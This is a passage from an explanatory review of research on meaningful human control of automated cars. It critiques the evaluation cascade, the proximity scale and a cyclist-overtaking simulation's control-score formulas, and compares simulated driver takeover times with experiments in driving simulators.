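The hardest conflict concerns the time a driver takes to respond. Alms and Wagner repeated a few of their 2025 runs with quicker drivers, whose average response was closer to 5 seconds than 7, and the road's capacity was 10% to 20% higher. Judging rules by capacity alone would therefore favor one that hurries drivers, even though a driver can take over quickly and still control the car badly afterwards, according to evidence cited in their 2026 paper. Spreading out the requests does not help with this, because each driver still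 gets the same 10 seconds. A more direct test of the driver's chance to act compares, for each takeover, the time a driver needs to notice the danger, choose a response and complete it with the time the traffic allows.

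## Calculating meaningful human control in a simulation

Comparing the time a driver needs with the time the traffic allows shows whether the driver had a chance to act. Meaningful human control also requires that somebody understand the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing), and that the vehicle respond to the relevant people's reasons (tracking). To quantify these conditions, the Delft group tried both a table in which assessors rate the people involved and a simulation that calculates a control score as an automated car repeatedly overtakes a cyclist.

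### The evaluation cascade

The rating table, known as the evaluation cascade, covers only tracing. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, assessors rate everyone who might control the vehicle, such as its driver and its designers, from 0 to 5 on four aspects. Only the best rating for each aspect counts, on the reasoning that one capable person may be enough. The assessors compare this rating with the score from the previous aspect and carry the lower of the two forward.

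Their example is a car that either a human or the automation can drive.

| Aspect | Rating | Score carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Exerting operational control | 5 | 5 |
| Involvement of a human | 4 | 4 |
| That human's ability to understand and use the system | 2 | 2 |
| That human's understanding of their moral responsibility | 2 | 2 out of 5 (final score) |

The third rating lowers the score to 2, and later ratings cannot raise it. Even if somebody had fully understood their moral responsibility and received a 5 in the last row, the final score would still have been 2.

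Keeping the lower score makes sense because every part of the condition is necessary. A driver who does not understand a car does not gain control of it by sincerely accepting responsibility for it. Averaging the four ratings would give 3.25, which would hide the problem because the top two rows are easy to score well on.

The cascade is flawed because it picks the best rating separately for each aspect, so two people can pass together when neither would pass alone. Suppose a designer gets 5 for understanding the system and 1 for moral awareness, while the driver gets 1 and 5. If the first two aspects also score 5, the car receives full marks. Yet nobody satisfies the tracing condition, as in the case of the programmers and the commanders. Assessors could avoid this problem by taking the lower of each person's two ratings and then the highest of those results, which would give a score of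 1 here.

In the example, Santoni de Sio and colleagues also depart from the rule by attributing the 5 and the 4 to the automation, although only human agents are supposed to count. If the best human rating for either aspect was below 2, the final score should have been lower.

In their paper on the three crashes, Calvert and colleagues gave yes-or-no answers on whether drivers and designers satisfied the tracing condition, whereas the cascade allows for degrees. Its most useful output is probably the row where the score drops, because that is where a designer or regulator should look for a remedy. The score is still somebody's judgement, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues caution that notions such as responsibility "are not meant to be quantified" and will always keep a qualitative element.

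### The proximity scale

To assess tracking, researchers must first decide which reasons the vehicle should respond to. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio developed the proximity scale to help with this. It orders reasons, and the people or institutions that hold them, from proximal (close) to distal (remote), by how closely they influence the vehicle's behaviour in time and space.

When a driver overtakes a cyclist, the immediate intention to steer around the bicycle is at the proximal end. The plan to pass before the next bend is slightly more distal, and the wish to be at work by nine is more distal still. Traffic law and the values behind it, such as protecting cyclists, are near the distal end.

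A reason's position on the scale does not indicate its importance. The driver's intention to pull out is the reason closest to the car's movement, but a law against passing too closely should override it. Calvert and Mecacci note that a society might allow more freedom to a driver rushing to an emergency room than to one rushing to work. Both drivers have the same proximal intention, to go faster, so a car that responded only to that intention would treat them alike. Santoni de Sio and colleagues argue that nobody should standardise the choice of relevant people and reasons once and for all.

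Even one driver's reasons can be hard to establish. The group's preliminary research found that drivers' intentions did not always match their behaviour. A car that inferred its driver's reasons from past driving might therefore respond to habits the driver would not endorse.

### One car, one cyclist and 200 encounters

Calvert and Mecacci first drew diagrams of everything that might affect tracking and tracing, from social norms to a driver's training. They considered a full calculation infeasible, so they chose a small case and left out laws and most social values.

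In the simulation, a level 4 car travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) comes up behind a cyclist riding at 4 metres per second. The street has traffic in both directions. The car has 60 seconds to overtake, which the model divides into steps of 0.1 seconds. The encounter runs 200 times, and the model updates the car's settings after each run.

The cyclist weaves up to 0.6 metres either way in a regular wave, and a random component adds up to 0.2 metres. These movements are large compared with the 1.2 metres of lane left after subtracting the widths of the car and the bicycle. The car measures the gap, decides to overtake and then completes the manoeuvre without checking again. At these speeds it needs about 1.5 seconds to gain the 12 metres that the model requires for overtaking, which can be long enough for the cyclist to drift into its path. If the gap closes completely, the model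 records a bad encounter, which Calvert and Mecacci note would be a collision unless the car acted to avoid it.

The simulation models only this encounter, not traffic flow. No vehicles queue behind the car, and oncoming traffic is represented only by a centre line that the car should keep away from. The simulation therefore cannot show how an automated car affects other drivers when it spends 20 seconds behind a bicycle.

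### Scoring safety and trip duration

The control score is the sum of a tracking score and a tracing score. For tracking, Calvert and Mecacci give the car two reasons to respond to: a general moral wish to avoid accidents and not make anyone feel unsafe, and the driver's wish for a short trip. The tracking score is the sum of the scores for these two reasons.

safety score = [ log(a₁ × x / v) + log(a₂ × y / v) ] / b

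Here x is the sideways distance from the car to the cyclist, y is the car's distance to the centre line and v is the car's speed. Calvert and Mecacci set a₁ and a₂ to 1 and b to 5, and they limit the result to between 0 and 1. They chose logarithms because a little extra distance matters much more when the car is very close to something than when it is further away.

With these settings, however, the formula gives a safety score of zero no matter how much room the cyclist has. Both distances are at most a little over a metre and the speed is 12, so each logarithm is of a number well below 1 and is negative. The lower limit then raises the negative total to zero. Under the decision rule described below, a car with a score of zero would never overtake, but the simulated car did, so the program presumably used other units or settings. Distances in centimetres would work. At 12 metres per second,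 a car 60 centimetres from both the cyclist and the centre line would then score 0.64, using natural logarithms.

The factors a₁ and a₂ would still be unable to make the cyclist count for more than the line. Calvert and Mecacci include them so that researchers can calibrate each half of the formula, but multiplying inside a logarithm only adds a constant. Doubling a₁ raises the score by the same amount at every distance, until the score reaches its upper limit. Without that limit, the score for a given amount of room is always highest when the car is exactly halfway between the cyclist and the line. On an empty street, most people would probably prefer the car to move closer to the line and give the cyclist more space.

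The second score measures how well the car satisfies the wish for a short trip:

duration score = 0.8 / ∛T + 0.2 × (v₀ − |v − v₀|) / v₀

T is the time the car takes to pass the cyclist, and v₀ is the driver's desired speed, 12 metres per second. The paper gives no unit for T. If T is in seconds and the car is travelling at the desired speed, the score is 1.0 after 1 second, 0.6 after 8 seconds and 0.47 after 27 seconds.

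### Scoring knowledge and capacity

Tracing is the product of two other scores:

knowledge = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 1 / kʰ)

capacity = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × B / k)

k is the number of encounters so far, and B is the number of those that were bad. The parameter h determines how quickly experience becomes knowledge. Calvert and Mecacci list no value for h, so the following examples assume h is 1.

Suppose the car has met the cyclist ten times and two of the encounters were bad. Knowledge is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.94. Bad encounters make up a fifth of the total, so capacity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.8. Multiplying the two gives a tracing score of 0.75.

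Calvert and Mecacci multiply these scores because knowledge and capacity are of little use without each other. For example, someone who knows how to drive but cannot move or give instructions cannot control a car.

### When the car overtakes

The car overtakes as soon as the following condition holds:

2 × knowledge × capacity × safety score > duration score

The factor of 2 balances the two sides of the condition and has no physical meaning. A high duration score keeps the car behind the cyclist, because a car that has only just reached the cyclist has lost little time and can wait for a better gap. As it waits, its duration score falls, until a moderately safe gap is enough.

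The tracing score determines how safe the gap has to be. When the duration score is 0.6, a car with a tracing score of 0.4 needs a safety score above 0.75, while a car with a tracing score of 0.8 needs only 0.38. Calvert and Mecacci assume that more able drivers and vehicles are more willing to overtake. This is plausible for a skilled driver, but it also means that the car accepts less safe gaps as its tracing score rises.

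The model also chooses the passing distance and speed that give the highest tracking score. It adds 1 centimetre to the distance for every bad encounter so far. The car could also have learned to pass more slowly, but its speed stayed at 12 metres per second under all the settings that Calvert and Mecacci considered acceptable.

They report that bad encounters became rarer and the control score rose as the car gained experience. The car also overtook sooner. They write in their discussion section that travel time increased, but this is probably a slip, because they present it as a reason for the higher score and a longer time would lower the score.

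### Why the control score rose

Part of the increase was guaranteed because the knowledge score depends only on the number of encounters and rises with it. With h at 1, the score goes from 0.4 at the first encounter to almost 1 at the 200th. Comparing cars with different records shows the effect on tracing most clearly.

| Encounters | Bad encounters | Knowledge | Capacity | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
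| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cars in the second and third rows have the same share of bad encounters, but the one with more encounters scores higher. The car in the last row would hit half the cyclists it meets if nobody took evasive action, yet it scores higher than a car that has met one cyclist and passed safely.

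The formula can also explain the quicker overtaking. Suppose the safety score is always 0.6, no encounter goes badly and T counts the seconds since the encounter began. At the first encounter, the left side of the overtaking condition is 0.48, and the car has to wait about 23 seconds for its duration score to fall to that level. It waits about 2 seconds at the second encounter and less than a second by the fourth, even though the cyclist, the street and the gap are the same each time and the car has learned nothing about them.

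The decline in bad encounters is better evidence of learning, because the car changes its behaviour in response to something that went wrong. After each bad encounter, it aims to leave an extra centimetre, which adds up to 20 centimetres after 20 bad encounters. But a programmer could add this simple rule to any car without calculating a control score. Calvert and Mecacci could have tested what each part of the model contributed by holding the knowledge score constant, or by removing the extra centimetre, and running the 200 encounters again, but they report no such runs. They explain that comparing their method with a benchmark would not be valid, partly because some ethical risks may be impossible to quantify. That is a reason not to rank their method against others, but they could still have switched off one part of their own model.

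The count of bad encounters also leaves out a great deal, because the model counts an encounter as bad only if the gap closes completely. Passing a cyclist at 43 km/h with 5 centimetres to spare therefore counts as a good experience. The safety reason was supposed to include not making people feel unsafe, and a real cyclist would surely feel unsafe at that distance. The safety score would fall, but the encounter would still count as a success in the capacity score.

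### Whose knowledge the score measures

Tracing concerns what a person understands. Calvert and Mecacci apply the knowledge and capacity scores to the "vehicle/driver", but in a level 4 car the automation does the overtaking, so the experience that raises the score is at least partly the vehicle's. They also presume that the driver or the designers already understand their moral role, and leave this half of the tracing condition out of the formula. The tracing score can therefore approach its maximum without any person learning anything.

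The cascade, by contrast, would cap the same car's final score at 2 if assessors gave its designers 2 out of 5 for moral awareness and nobody else scored higher, regardless of how many cyclists the car had passed.

The vehicle's experience could help a person satisfy the tracing condition. A designer who studied the records of the 200 encounters might understand the car's limits much better. The simulation contains no such designer, so its results would be the same whether a company read its records or ignored them.

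Experience is also an unreliable measure of a person's understanding. In a review of automation in other forms of transport, *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) discusses the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. One cause it lists is that the pilots did not know Boeing had installed a new automatic control system. A formula that counts flights would have given an experienced pilot close to the maximum score for knowledge.

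Automation can also increase what a person needs to know, as Heikoop and colleagues estimated it does at level 2. A software update might also make part of a driver's knowledge obsolete. The formula cannot represent this because k never goes down.

### Adding tracking to tracing

Calvert and Mecacci add the tracking and tracing scores together, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other, even though meaningful human control requires both.

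Suppose one car has a tracking score of 1.6 and a tracing score of 0.1, while another scores 0.9 and 0.8. Adding the scores gives both cars a control score of 1.7. The first car drives much as people would want, but hardly anybody understands it. Calling the two equally controlled hides the gap that the theory was meant to expose. Multiplying the scores would make the difference clear, giving 0.16 and 0.72. Calvert and Mecacci multiply knowledge by capacity for the same reason, and this reasoning seems to apply just as well here.

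The sum also favours tracking, although Calvert and Mecacci describe the two conditions as having equal weights. Tracking is itself a sum of two scores that can each reach about 1, while tracing is a product that cannot exceed 1, so a perfect tracking score contributes about twice as much as a perfect tracing score.

Within tracking, saving time can offset danger. Passing the cyclist in 1 second instead of 8 raises the duration score by 0.4, which cancels out a fall in the safety score from 0.8 to 0.4. The cyclist bears most of the risk, though the driver gains the time. The overtaking condition sets a minimum level of safety, but that minimum falls as the car waits. If society ranks the cyclist's safety above the driver's punctuality, the model needs a fixed safety limit that applies however much time the car would save.

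### The authors' defence

Calvert and Mecacci anticipate much of this criticism. They call the case an "arbitrary demonstration" of their approach and warn against reading much into the absolute values. They started with plausible settings and adjusted them until the model was stable. They say they have no evidence for or against adding tracking to tracing, and they invite other researchers to propose formulas with better theoretical foundations.

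This defence of the attempt is fair, because engineers cannot criticise or improve a calculation that nobody has written down. The formulas let readers see exactly where the theory differs from the numbers. The simulation does show that a program can weigh a human reason for safety against a human reason for speed and act on the result.

The defence works less well for the control score. Calvert and Mecacci argue that nobody can define 100% meaningful human control, so a score makes most sense in comparisons, such as whether some element of control has increased since an earlier time. But the knowledge formula guarantees an increase over time, which undermines those comparisons. They also go further than the defence in their abstract, where they write that the case "shows the validity of the developed approach". Santoni de Sio and colleagues later cited the work as a demonstration that designers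 can apply meaningful human control quantitatively. The work shows that designers can compute a score, but it doesn't show that the score measures control.

### What later work changes

Calvert, Johnsen and George extend the proximity scale from people to vehicles and infrastructure, since both can embody human reasons. They place vehicle regulations and road design at the distal end, and the limits in a car's control software and the signals at a junction nearer the proximal end. They concede that the exact position of some components is debatable.

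They also distinguish two ways control can improve. A driver or a car may learn from experience, for example by keeping a larger distance after nearly hitting something. Or someone outside the car may deliberately change it or train its driver, as when a manufacturer issues a software update. All the learning in the cyclist simulation is of the first kind. Applying this distinction when measuring control would require recording who learned what, so that the car's experience is no longer mistaken for a designer's understanding.

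Calvert and colleagues also suggest adding a safety buffer to allow for mismatches between the reasons built into the automation and those of real people. The buffer could be extra time for a transition of control or a request for the occupant to confirm an action. They write this as an equation but give no method for calculating the buffer's size. Too large a buffer causes problems too, as Waymo found when its cars' confirmation requests piled up during the San Francisco power cut.

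Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, generalises the approach to any autonomous system, including weapons and medical software. The framework has nine principles and a five-part process. Designers list the system's parts, identify who influences it closely and who influences it from a distance, and work out how each condition applies. The framework does not produce a score, and Calvert describes research on quantitative assessment as ongoing and specific to each field. The paper also leaves the technical design of tracking outside its scope.

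One of the nine principles, redundancy, would nevertheless affect a score. Calvert adds this principle, which means having backup in case one part of the system fails, and notes that it is new to the theory. The evaluation cascade counts only the best rating, so a second competent supervisor does not change the result, even though having one would make the system safer if the first fell ill.

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a Delft dissertation from June 2026, returns to the problem of overtaking a cyclist. This time, the reasons that should influence a car's manoeuvres come from interviews with experts on automated vehicles. The experts' reasons depended on context, and several often applied at once, so Suryana argues against treating them as fixed values or isolated terms in a formula. The 2020 simulation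 used such terms to score safety and duration.

Suryana then translates reasons into a form that software can use and adds a supervisory layer to the car's existing planning and control systems. This layer evaluates possible trajectories against the reasons of the people affected. The method scores each trajectory for several people and includes a function for the balance between them, whereas Calvert and Mecacci represented the cyclist's interests only through a general wish for safety. It therefore compares the actions open to the car at a given moment instead of producing one overall control score. Somebody still has to choose whose reasons to include, and experts on automated vehicles may not speak for cyclists.

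In the dissertation's simulator experiments with people, Suryana also found that data on behaviour could capture some aspects of tracking in particular interactions, but that tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone. The capacity score in the cyclist simulation tries to do this by calculating part of tracing from the car's record of good and bad encounters. A better formula would not solve the problem, because the record does not include what the people responsible for the car know or what they believe they are answerable for.

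## How simulated takeovers compare with those of real drivers

Calvert and colleagues modelled their simulated emergency on an experiment with real people in a driving simulator at the carmaker Daimler, which Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) reported in *What determines the take-over time*. The simulated and real takeovers can therefore be compared fairly directly.

### The Daimler experiment

Participants sat in a Mercedes cabin on a moving platform, surrounded by a projected motorway. The car drove itself behind an SUV at 120 km/h, with a time gap of 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5 seconds. Participants didn't have to watch the road and spent the drive typing short texts or searching the internet on the central display. The analysis covers 89 drivers aged 20 to 72.

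The drivers received three takeover requests. The first two came 12 seconds before an obstacle and served as practice. The third, after about 26 minutes of automated driving, was an emergency. The SUV ahead swerved out of the lane 50 metres before a broken-down vehicle. The automation requested a takeover and began to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, which left between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds until a collision if the driver did nothing. A convoy filled the left lane, so only braking could prevent a crash. Zeeb and colleagues deliberately made the situation too hard for some drivers.

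They then sorted the drivers by where they had looked in the minute before the request.

| Group average | High-risk (20 drivers) | Medium-risk (36) | Low-risk (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at the display | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Longest time without looking at the road | 44 s | 21 s | 9 s |
| Share of the minute spent looking at the road ahead | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Time from request to braking | 2.31 s | 1.86 s | 1.63 s |

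On average, drivers looked at the road 0.69 seconds after the request and touched the steering wheel after 1.14 seconds. These times did not differ significantly between the groups, but braking times did. Zeeb and colleagues infer that distraction delays a driver's understanding of the scene but hardly affects the reflex of looking up and grabbing the wheel. This supports the Delft decision to make reaction time depend on awareness.

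However, Calvert and colleagues reverse the groups of drivers. They write that high-risk drivers look away from the road more often, but in the experiment these drivers looked away less often because each look away lasted so long. A modeller who followed Calvert and colleagues' description would treat the most careful drivers as the least aware.

### Comparing the reaction times

Calvert and colleagues say the emergency case lets them validate their framework against empirical data. They report no reaction times for the three groups, but their formulas give 1.07 to 1.16 seconds at the takeover request, depending on the traffic, and never more than 1.3 seconds. The fastest group at Daimler averaged 1.63 seconds.

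Part of this difference may come from what the researchers timed. Zeeb and colleagues timed drivers until the brake pedal had moved a tenth of its travel, whereas the Delft paper in one place describes its reaction time as thinking time only. Adding half a second for foot movement would bring the simulated driver close to the low-risk group, but it would still be about 0.65 seconds faster than the high-risk group.

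The model also allows only small differences between drivers. The high-risk Daimler group braked 0.68 seconds later than the low-risk group, but varying the simulated driver's capacity from 0.8 to 1.2, as van Lint and Calvert did, changes the reaction time at the takeover by only 0.31 seconds. The takeover request overloads every simulated driver so heavily that even a standard driver's reaction time is within 0.14 seconds of the maximum. To reproduce the Daimler groups, the model would need drivers who differ in awareness before the request, but Calvert and colleagues left out this inattention.

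Simulated and real takeovers agree only qualitatively, in that drivers with less awareness respond later in both. Calvert and colleagues claim "face validity" for their results, meaning that the results look plausible given existing research, and this comparison supports little more than that.

### The real drivers swerved

In the Daimler experiment, 45% of high-risk drivers and 15% of low-risk drivers crashed, 14 people across these two groups. Only two drivers in the whole experiment hit the broken-down vehicle; all the other collisions were with vehicles in the left lane.

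Late braking alone would not have made a crash inevitable. With the shortest following gap, the obstacle was about 133 metres away at the takeover request. To stop in time, an average high-risk driver would have had to brake at about 6.0 metres per second squared and an average low-risk driver at about 5.2, both of which a car can exceed on a dry road. Most of the drivers who crashed steered into a lane full of traffic.

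The simulated driver can only brake, because the simulated road has a single lane, whereas many of the real drivers tried to change lanes despite the convoy. The simulated driver crashes when it cannot stop within the available distance, while most of the real crashes followed a wrong decision. More distance would help the simulated driver, but a real driver also needs time to check the next lane, or perhaps a car that resists being steered into it.

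Nine of the 89 drivers never braked. The Delft model has no such driver.

### Takeover time and the time available

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and distinguished three things researchers often conflate. Takeover time is the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. The outcome is how well the takeover goes, including whether the driver finds it stressful.

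The distinction matters because drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which the review summarises, the average takeover time was 2.10 seconds when drivers had 5 seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had 7. In 2015, Melcher and colleagues gave drivers 10 seconds and measured a median takeover time of 3.5 seconds. The takeover times simulated in the Delft and TransAID models fall on either side of these results.

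| Drivers | Time budget | Reaction or takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Delft emergency simulation | None: control passes at the request | 1.07–1.16 s |
| Daimler experiment | 4.9–6.6 s | Group averages of 1.63–2.31 s |
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s or 7 s | Averages of 2.10 s and 2.89 s |
| Melcher and colleagues | 10 s | Median of 3.5 s, range of 1.4–6.7 s |
| TransAID simulation | 10 s | Average of 7 s |

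Even the slowest driver in Melcher's experiment responded sooner than the average simulated driver in TransAID. This suggests that the TransAID setting is cautious, although people may well respond more slowly on a quiet road than in an experiment. Response time also matters for traffic, because quicker responses raised the capacity of Alms and Wagner's simulated road.

Drivers can respond quickly and still take over badly. In a second experiment, Zeeb and colleagues (*Is take-over time all that matters?*, 2016) had 79 drivers take over in non-critical situations. Reading, writing or watching a video had little effect, if any, on how soon they intervened, but those who had been reading the news or watching a video drifted 8 or 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane. A model that represents distraction only as a delay would not reproduce this drift.

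Liang and colleagues suggest that cars should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. They subtracted measured takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies recommended, and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The average buffer partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended budget was the longest one tested or the only one. Liang and colleagues also expect outcomes to get worse when the budget is too long, since drivers may take an early request for a false alarm, but they leave this for future experiments to measure.

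The review also raises a problem with the shortest time to collision, the main safety measure in the Delft emergency. A driver can score well on it by braking abruptly. In the Delft motorway experiment, abrupt braking set off the congestion.

### Urgency and traffic density

In the Delft model, a driver who takes over with less room is more overloaded and reacts more slowly. But *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that average takeover times were shorter in more urgent situations. These results can be partly reconciled, since a driver with time to spare may choose to wait, while an overloaded driver may be unable to respond sooner. Still, a simulation that reproduces only the overload will get the overall trend wrong.

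The model does better on the direction of traffic density's effect, since simulated drivers, like real ones, react more slowly in denser traffic, but the increase is much smaller. Liang and colleagues tabulate a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. The first and last of the Delft emergency runs, with about 7 and 12 vehicles per kilometre, correspond to light and medium traffic. The simulated reaction time rises by 0.09 seconds between these runs, compared with 0.74 in the experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that real drivers have to check the neighbouring lanes.

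Du, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time*, found that heavy oncoming traffic generally made takeovers worse. But drivers under low cognitive load paid more attention to the road when oncoming traffic was heavy, and responded more quickly. That exception fits the rising part of the Delft awareness curve. Some extra demand seems to help a driver who has little to do, as Calvert and colleagues assumed.

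### What drivers look at and what they know

In the Delft model, awareness at a headway of 2.4 seconds is 1.0 for a manual driver, 0.98 at level 2 and 0.78 at level 3. Eye-tracking shows a larger drop. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which drivers directed 75% of their gaze at the road when driving manually and 41% when the car drove itself. The texting drivers at Daimler directed between 1% and 13% of their gaze at the road.

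But gaze is an imperfect measure of awareness. Cai and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 people in a simulated level 3 car, whose only tasks were to supervise the car and respond to its requests. During automated driving, they still looked for long periods at a tablet that showed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. A driver who reads about roadworks ahead may be better prepared than one who is staring at the back of a lorry. A modeller who used eye-tracking to set a simulated driver's awareness would have to distinguish reading that tablet from watching a video.

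Awareness also seems to return in stages. In a German simulator study, *Übergabe von hochautomatisiertem Fahren zu manueller Steuerung* ("Handover from highly automated driving to manual control"), distracted drivers took 12 to 15 seconds to look at both the side mirror and the speedometer, up to 5 seconds longer than manual drivers in the same situation. They had presumably begun to steer or brake much earlier. A typical TransAID driver is fully aware again about 9.5 seconds after the request, which is at least of the same order. The Delft paper gives no length for the recovery period, so its drivers cannot be checked this way.

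Modelers could use these findings to replace the single awareness number with several, such as whether the driver has seen the car ahead, the next lane and their own speed, and let each recover at its own measured pace. A simulated driver might then brake in time but swerve into a convoy, as happened at Daimler.

### Workload is the least tested link

The Delft chain starts with workload, where the evidence for its numbers is weakest. The takeover demand of 1.2 is supposed to peak at the request and fade within seconds. Most experiments measure workload with a questionnaire after the drive, which cannot detect such a short peak. Heart rate and similar signals can track a driver from moment to moment, but Liang and colleagues warn that they are noisy and only indirectly related to mental states.

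Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested an emergency fairly similar to the Delft one. Thirty-two drivers followed a car that braked as hard as possible, either at the moment of the takeover request or one second later. In some drives they received full control, while in others the automation kept half of it. Zhou and colleagues saw no obvious association between workload and reaction time in the urgent cases, although the Delft model depends on one. Drivers rated their workload after each drive of about four minutes, and averaging it over the whole drive may have hidden an association.

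The Delft emergency has no run in which the automation keeps braking, and Zhou and colleagues' main result is relevant to that case. When the automation kept half the control, drivers generally braked later but came less close to a collision. In the urgent cases, 26 of the 32 drivers increased their shortest time to collision by more than 0.2 seconds. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that high workload explains why shared control made some drivers less safe, but the group that did clearly worse in their table has only one person in it.

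### A better rule for when drivers brake

Real drivers may not have a reaction time that exists before the emergency does. As a car gets closer, its image grows in the driver's eye, an effect known as visual looming. For a car of width w, at a distance s and a closing speed Δv, the rate of growth is approximately:

looming = w × Δv / s²

If the distance halves and the closing speed stays the same, looming quadruples. The US research report Safe-D (2021) found that models based on looming captured drivers' responses better than traditional reaction-time models. The direction of a driver's last glance also mattered.

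McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, who reviewed takeover research in 2019, suggest a compatible mechanism called evidence accumulation. The driver collects evidence that braking is necessary and acts when the total reaches a threshold. Strong looming brings the total to the threshold sooner, so the simulated driver responds faster in urgent situations without a separate rule for urgency. A driver looking at a screen collects little or no evidence until they look up. With this mechanism, a simulation could include failures that the automation doesn't detect, because the driver could respond to the road without a takeover request.

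This change would probably improve the Delft emergency more than the others discussed here. It would replace the reaction-time formula without changing the car-following formula. Van Lint and Calvert separated the two layers to allow this kind of change. Researchers would still have to measure the threshold and how much it varies.

### Fitting one driver or many

Liang and colleagues report that measured takeover times have a long tail, so some drivers need far longer than average. In Körber's heavy-traffic condition, the standard deviation was 1.17 seconds, or 41 metres of travel at the Delft speed. The entire range of reaction times in the Delft model is 0.7 seconds, or about 25 metres.

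A Delft master's thesis shows how hard it is to capture these differences. In *A Systematic Implementation and Validation of Distractions in TCI Traffic Models*, Dutruel (2025) developed a common way to represent distractions in models based on Fuller's theory, giving each distraction a trigger, an intensity and an effect on driving. Dutruel added this framework to a model from the same family as the Delft one, then adjusted its settings to fit two sets of driving data. One set, unpublished at the time, came from i4Driving, a European project on realistic models of human drivers, and the other came from a research centre in Queensland. Together they covered a continuous distraction that occupied the eyes and mind, and a sudden one involving sound.

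When Dutruel fitted the model to one driver at a time, it estimated headways significantly better than models built for a particular distraction. As a general calibrated model, it did no better than those models. Dutruel therefore concludes that the framework's advantage is flexibility, because it can represent different distractions without a new model for each. A traffic simulation needs settings that work for drivers nobody has measured, and the improvement in headway estimates did not carry over to that use.

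The thesis tests how distraction affects driving, but not takeovers. Dutruel had to change the project's direction several times, partly because of a lack of public data. This lack makes the i4Driving data valuable, because researchers need data to replace assumed functions with measured ones.

### Whether drivers feel in control

These measurements don't show whether drivers feel in control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* describes an overtaking study in which 24 people aged 23 to 36, recruited around Delft University of Technology, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a force-feedback steering wheel. Their car kept a steady 50 km/h. Each person drove once manually and eight times with automation.

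In half the automated drives, the driver and the automation shared the steering by applying force to the wheel at the same time. In the other half, the driver took over the steering completely by pushing the wheel hard enough, and the automation took it back after the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second. At some point in every automated drive, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision.

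With shared steering, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force and kept a longer time to collision. The researchers found no significant difference in how smoothly the car moved or how much the driver and the automation steered against each other. The reaction times may not be fully comparable because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in each mode. In shared steering, they counted the moment when the driver's force opposed the automation's, and a driver might meet that condition early just by holding the wheel firmly.

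After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. The more their steering conflicted with the automation's, the less they felt that the car understood their intentions. Quicker reactions went with a weaker feeling of control, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In an exploratory analysis, people who resisted the automation more during shared steering tended to feel more in control.

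One possible explanation is that people judge their control by whether the car gives way to them, rather than by how early they notice a problem. The study had few participants, who were similar in age, and the researchers treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. Still, designers shouldn't assume that a confident driver can act in time, or that a driver who reacts quickly feels in control.

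### What driving simulators leave out

Nearly all these measurements come from driving simulators, which also differ from real driving. The Daimler drive took about 28 minutes, which is too short to show whether owners who use automation for months learn its limits, come to trust it too much or lose practice at driving.

Participants also expect to take over. Those at Daimler had been told that they might have to and had practised twice. Zhou's participants took over ten times in about 20 minutes of driving, and the Delft participants knew that the automation could steer them into a collision. Practice probably makes people faster, but it can also mislead them. Zeeb and colleagues suspect that two easy takeovers left their drivers unprepared for a hard one.

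Nobody in a simulator can get hurt. Zeeb and colleagues expected to find a limit to how long people would go without checking the road, but did not. This may reflect how people behave with automation, or only that the participants were safe and had been encouraged to use the display. Participants in the virtual-reality study also did not feel the car move.

These influences work in opposite directions, so researchers cannot correct for them by adding a fixed amount to every takeover time. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds across the experiments in Zhang's meta-analysis. Simulators may not explain the slower times, because the drivers, cars and situations also differed. A better-controlled test would have the same people perform the same takeovers in a simulator and on a closed track,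 although researchers could not safely reproduce the broken-down vehicle and the convoy on the track.

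## How far simulated traffic can predict real roads

Even if a simulated driver matches every measured takeover, the traffic model that includes it could still predict traffic incorrectly, because traffic depends on interactions among many drivers and machines. Researchers who call a traffic model valid may be making any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Delft traffic model |
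|---|---|---|
| The code does what its authors intended | Inspection of the code; test cases with known answers | Outsiders can check the 2018 version |
| The behaviour looks plausible | Agreement with general findings about drivers and traffic | Supported |
| The model reproduces measured traffic | Speeds, flows and gaps recorded on a real road | Not tested |
| The model predicts conditions nobody has yet observed | Correct forecasts for data that played no part in building it | Not tested |

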